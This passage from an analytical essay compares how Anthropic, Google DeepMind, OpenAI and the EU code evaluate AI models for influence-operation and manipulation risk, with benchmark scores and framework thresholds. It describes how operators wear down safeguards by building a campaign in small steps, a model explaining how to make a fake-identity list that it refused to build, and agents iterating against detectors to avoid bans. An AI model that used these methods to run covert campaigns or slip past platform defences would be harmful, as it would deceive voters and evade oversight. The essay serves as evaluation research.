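Such a trial would have to be large. Members of a network influence one another, so 200 people on one network provide much less information than 200 unconnected people. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale and a correlation of 0.02 within each network, a network of 200 provides as much information as about 40 independent people. An 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two arms would then require about 27 networks, or 5,400 people, in each arm. Detecting a one-point difference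 would require nine times as many. The largest persuasion study had about 77,000 participants, but they took part for only minutes, whereas this trial would last a month.

Participants who have consented to a test know that some accounts are fake, so they will probably be more suspicious than ordinary users. This may hurt repetitive scripts more than agents.

### End-to-end tests at Anthropic

The most detailed tests of whether a model can run a whole campaign are in Anthropic's system cards, where the company reports how new models performed before release. The model has to run a campaign for several simulated weeks across several simulated social media platforms, with tools for opening accounts, posting and tracking results. In one scenario, it tries to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate through a fake grassroots movement. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups and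 inflames them. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, with reduced safety training, to measure what the model can do rather than what it would agree to do.

Anthropic first ran the test before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, each scenario had 70 success criteria. Mythos Preview met 59.5% of them in the turnout scenario and 42.1% in the polarisation scenario. The older Opus 4.6 met 54.4% and 33.7%, and Sonnet 4.6 met 41.8% and 34.0%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. This must refer to an average across the scenarios, since Opus 4.6 also passed half in the turnout scenario. Mythos Preview's average was just over half, at 50.8%.

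Anthropic concluded that these models would still need substantial human direction. Mythos Preview could not effectively manage a network of personas by itself or coordinate what they posted.

In July 2026 Anthropic made the test harder. Models had to find phone numbers and email addresses before they could open accounts. They could read the replies to their posts, and the operator could change the campaign's objective halfway through. The simulated platforms still banned accounts and limited how often they could post. Each model ran each scenario eight times at three sizes of operation, for 48 runs per model. The table gives median scores for the largest size, out of 32.

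| Model, with reduced safety training | Lowering turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

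Anthropic interprets the scores using two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Tier 2 also requires it to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing. The 10% threshold is hard to interpret because it has no unit. For example, a person who chose every target but checked only 5% of the posts would exceed the threshold if oversight is measured by targeting decisions, but not if it is measured by posts.

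Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model was close to the maximum score, so the test could no longer separate models near the threshold, and Claude played the simulated users who made up the audience. Both reasons are sound, but they also show how little room the test had to measure differences between models. In July, Anthropic had judged Opus 5, which scored 26 for inflaming divisions, to be well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points higher, and the harder test had been useful for less than two months.

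### What the safeguards stop

The versions of these models with full safety training refused to run the campaigns, so the published scores describe what an operator could do with a similarly capable model without safeguards. Operators who run open-weight models already have ones without safeguards, though these may be less capable.

Models are harder to safeguard when a user builds up an influence operation in small steps. In April 2026 Anthropic reported results for 600 single prompts about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that approached an influence operation one step at a time, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. If each conversation were an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, an operator would have a 65% chance of succeeding at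 least once in ten tries. But real operators risk being banned when they try, and one success may produce only a small part of a campaign.

Later models were not clearly better. In separate multi-turn tests on elections, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 90% of the time, about the same as its predecessors. In one conversation, it repeatedly refused to create a list of supporters with invented identities but described how someone could make one. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 handled conversations about influence operations worse than Opus 5 had.

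Safety training may therefore do more to prevent agent-run operations than AI-assisted ones. A request to run an entire covert campaign is plainly illegitimate, while a person who directs each step can make most requests look like ordinary marketing.

### Completing steps and changing minds

A high score in Anthropic's test means that a model can carry out the work of an operation, but not that the operation would influence anyone. The Kenyan marketer also carried out the plan, but the batches of 50 posts reached no real people.

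A count of completed steps doesn't show how much each step matters. Suppose a model completes 31 of a campaign's 32 steps but fails to obtain accounts. It would score 97%, even though nobody would see its posts. Another model might complete only 20 steps but reach a million people by persuading one trusted influencer to repeat its story. Anthropic's rubric may give some credit for such results, but in the simulation they depend on how Claude plays the users.

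A score also can't measure uplift without a comparison, and Anthropic gives no score for a human team or for scripted accounts. Scripts have opened accounts in bulk, posted on schedule and tracked views for years, so a scripted network might earn a fair number of the 32 points. If it scored 12, Mythos 5.1's 29.5 would represent 17.5 extra points of campaign work, but the difference wouldn't measure any effect on opinion. The test has no arm in which a person uses the same model as a writing aid, so it can't show what autonomy adds.

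Anthropic does ask what people could do without the model when it tests for biological risk. Its system card for Mythos Preview includes two "uplift trials" in biology. For the later Mythos 5.2, teams worked on two demanding scientific tasks. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 participants in one task and 14 of 16 in the other thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Participants' guesses are a weak substitute for a control group, but even these would improve the testing of influence operations. Anthropic could have experienced campaigners attempt its simulation with and without Claude, and compare their scores.

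### Google DeepMind's tests on people

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method in which researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group has no AI. The other two interact with a model under "explicit" or "non-explicit" steering, which presumably differ in whether the model is instructed to manipulate. The researchers then measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on them, and explain the study. They assess both the model's efficacy, or how well manipulation works, and its propensity, or how readily the model attempts it.

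Comparing the groups with and without AI measures the AI's effect on real people, which Anthropic's simulation cannot do. The two steering groups help separate what a malicious operator adds from what the model does anyway. But, as in the academic persuasion experiments, the researchers supply the audience, so the study measures persuasion but not the other parts of an influence operation.

This emphasis fits the threshold Google DeepMind uses. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation that September. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), it covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in particular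 high-stakes contexts. Anthropic's Tier 1, by contrast, depends on how much work the model automates. A model that ran thousands of unpersuasive accounts would therefore meet Tier 1 but not Google DeepMind's threshold, while a very persuasive model that couldn't open an account might meet only Google DeepMind's.

Google DeepMind calls its capability level for manipulation exploratory. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety frameworks by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, contrasts this level with the company's biological, chemical and cyber thresholds, which are defined by uplift. The April 2026 version of the framework still classes manipulation as a misuse risk (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

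### Whether to track the risk

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, which lists the capabilities it tests for severe risks before releasing a model. The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A comparison by the software company Future AGI (2026) still lists the April 2025 version as current, with biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as its tracked categories.

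Several of OpenAI's criteria fit influence operations poorly. Propaganda is old, its effects are hard to measure, and they usually build slowly enough for platforms and journalists to respond. Elections are an exception, because a result based on a late deception may be impossible to reverse.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the code's reasoning in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code. These risks can cascade, do damage out of proportion to their cause, or be hard to contain. The template defines manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes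 decision-makers. This would cover efforts aimed at decision-makers, like the Emirati operator's UN testimony. Developers following the template would always assess manipulation, whatever else they chose to test. OpenAI has signed the code, so it must still assess manipulation even though its own framework leaves out persuasion.

In practice, the two approaches differ in when a developer looks for the risk. Investigations find operators who are already using a developer's product, as OpenAI's reports show, and they provide evidence from real campaigns that no laboratory test can match. But they can't warn anyone about a model before its release, and they miss operators who use other developers' models. A tracked risk requires tests before release, and those tests are of little use if they can't show whether a model has crossed the risk threshold. Anthropic's inconclusive result supports OpenAI's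 doubts about measurement, but such results can also lead to better tests, and Anthropic says it is developing one.

Anthropic seems to have changed its approach to manipulation. In December 2025, it described a compliance framework that covered cyber offence, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but did not list manipulation. By September 2026, the framework included the two manipulation tiers. The EU code is probably part of the reason, since Anthropic uses the framework to meet its obligations under that code, among other rules.

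### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's threat report also breaks down uplift, using the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to computer intrusions. As an example of speed and scale, one criminal group used agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Depth seems to mean how far an attacker gets into each target. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

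The scheme transfers only partly to influence operations. Speed helps an operator spread a story before anyone can rebut it, but doesn't help much in winning trust over a year. Scale helps less than in hacking, because each extra post competes for the same readers, while breaking into one company doesn't usually make the next one's data less valuable. Depth could stand for how far a person's beliefs change, but a propagandist can't see whether a reader is convinced the way a hacker can see that a password works. The scheme also has no obvious place for reach, so a million unread posts would count as a gain in scale.

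One method from the intrusions may also work well in influence operations. A suspected Russian espionage operator had agents check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it passed. An account ban gives an influence operator similarly clear feedback. Agents could therefore learn to avoid bans long before they learned what persuades people. Anthropic's simulation, which includes bans and posting limits, tests an early form of ban avoidance.
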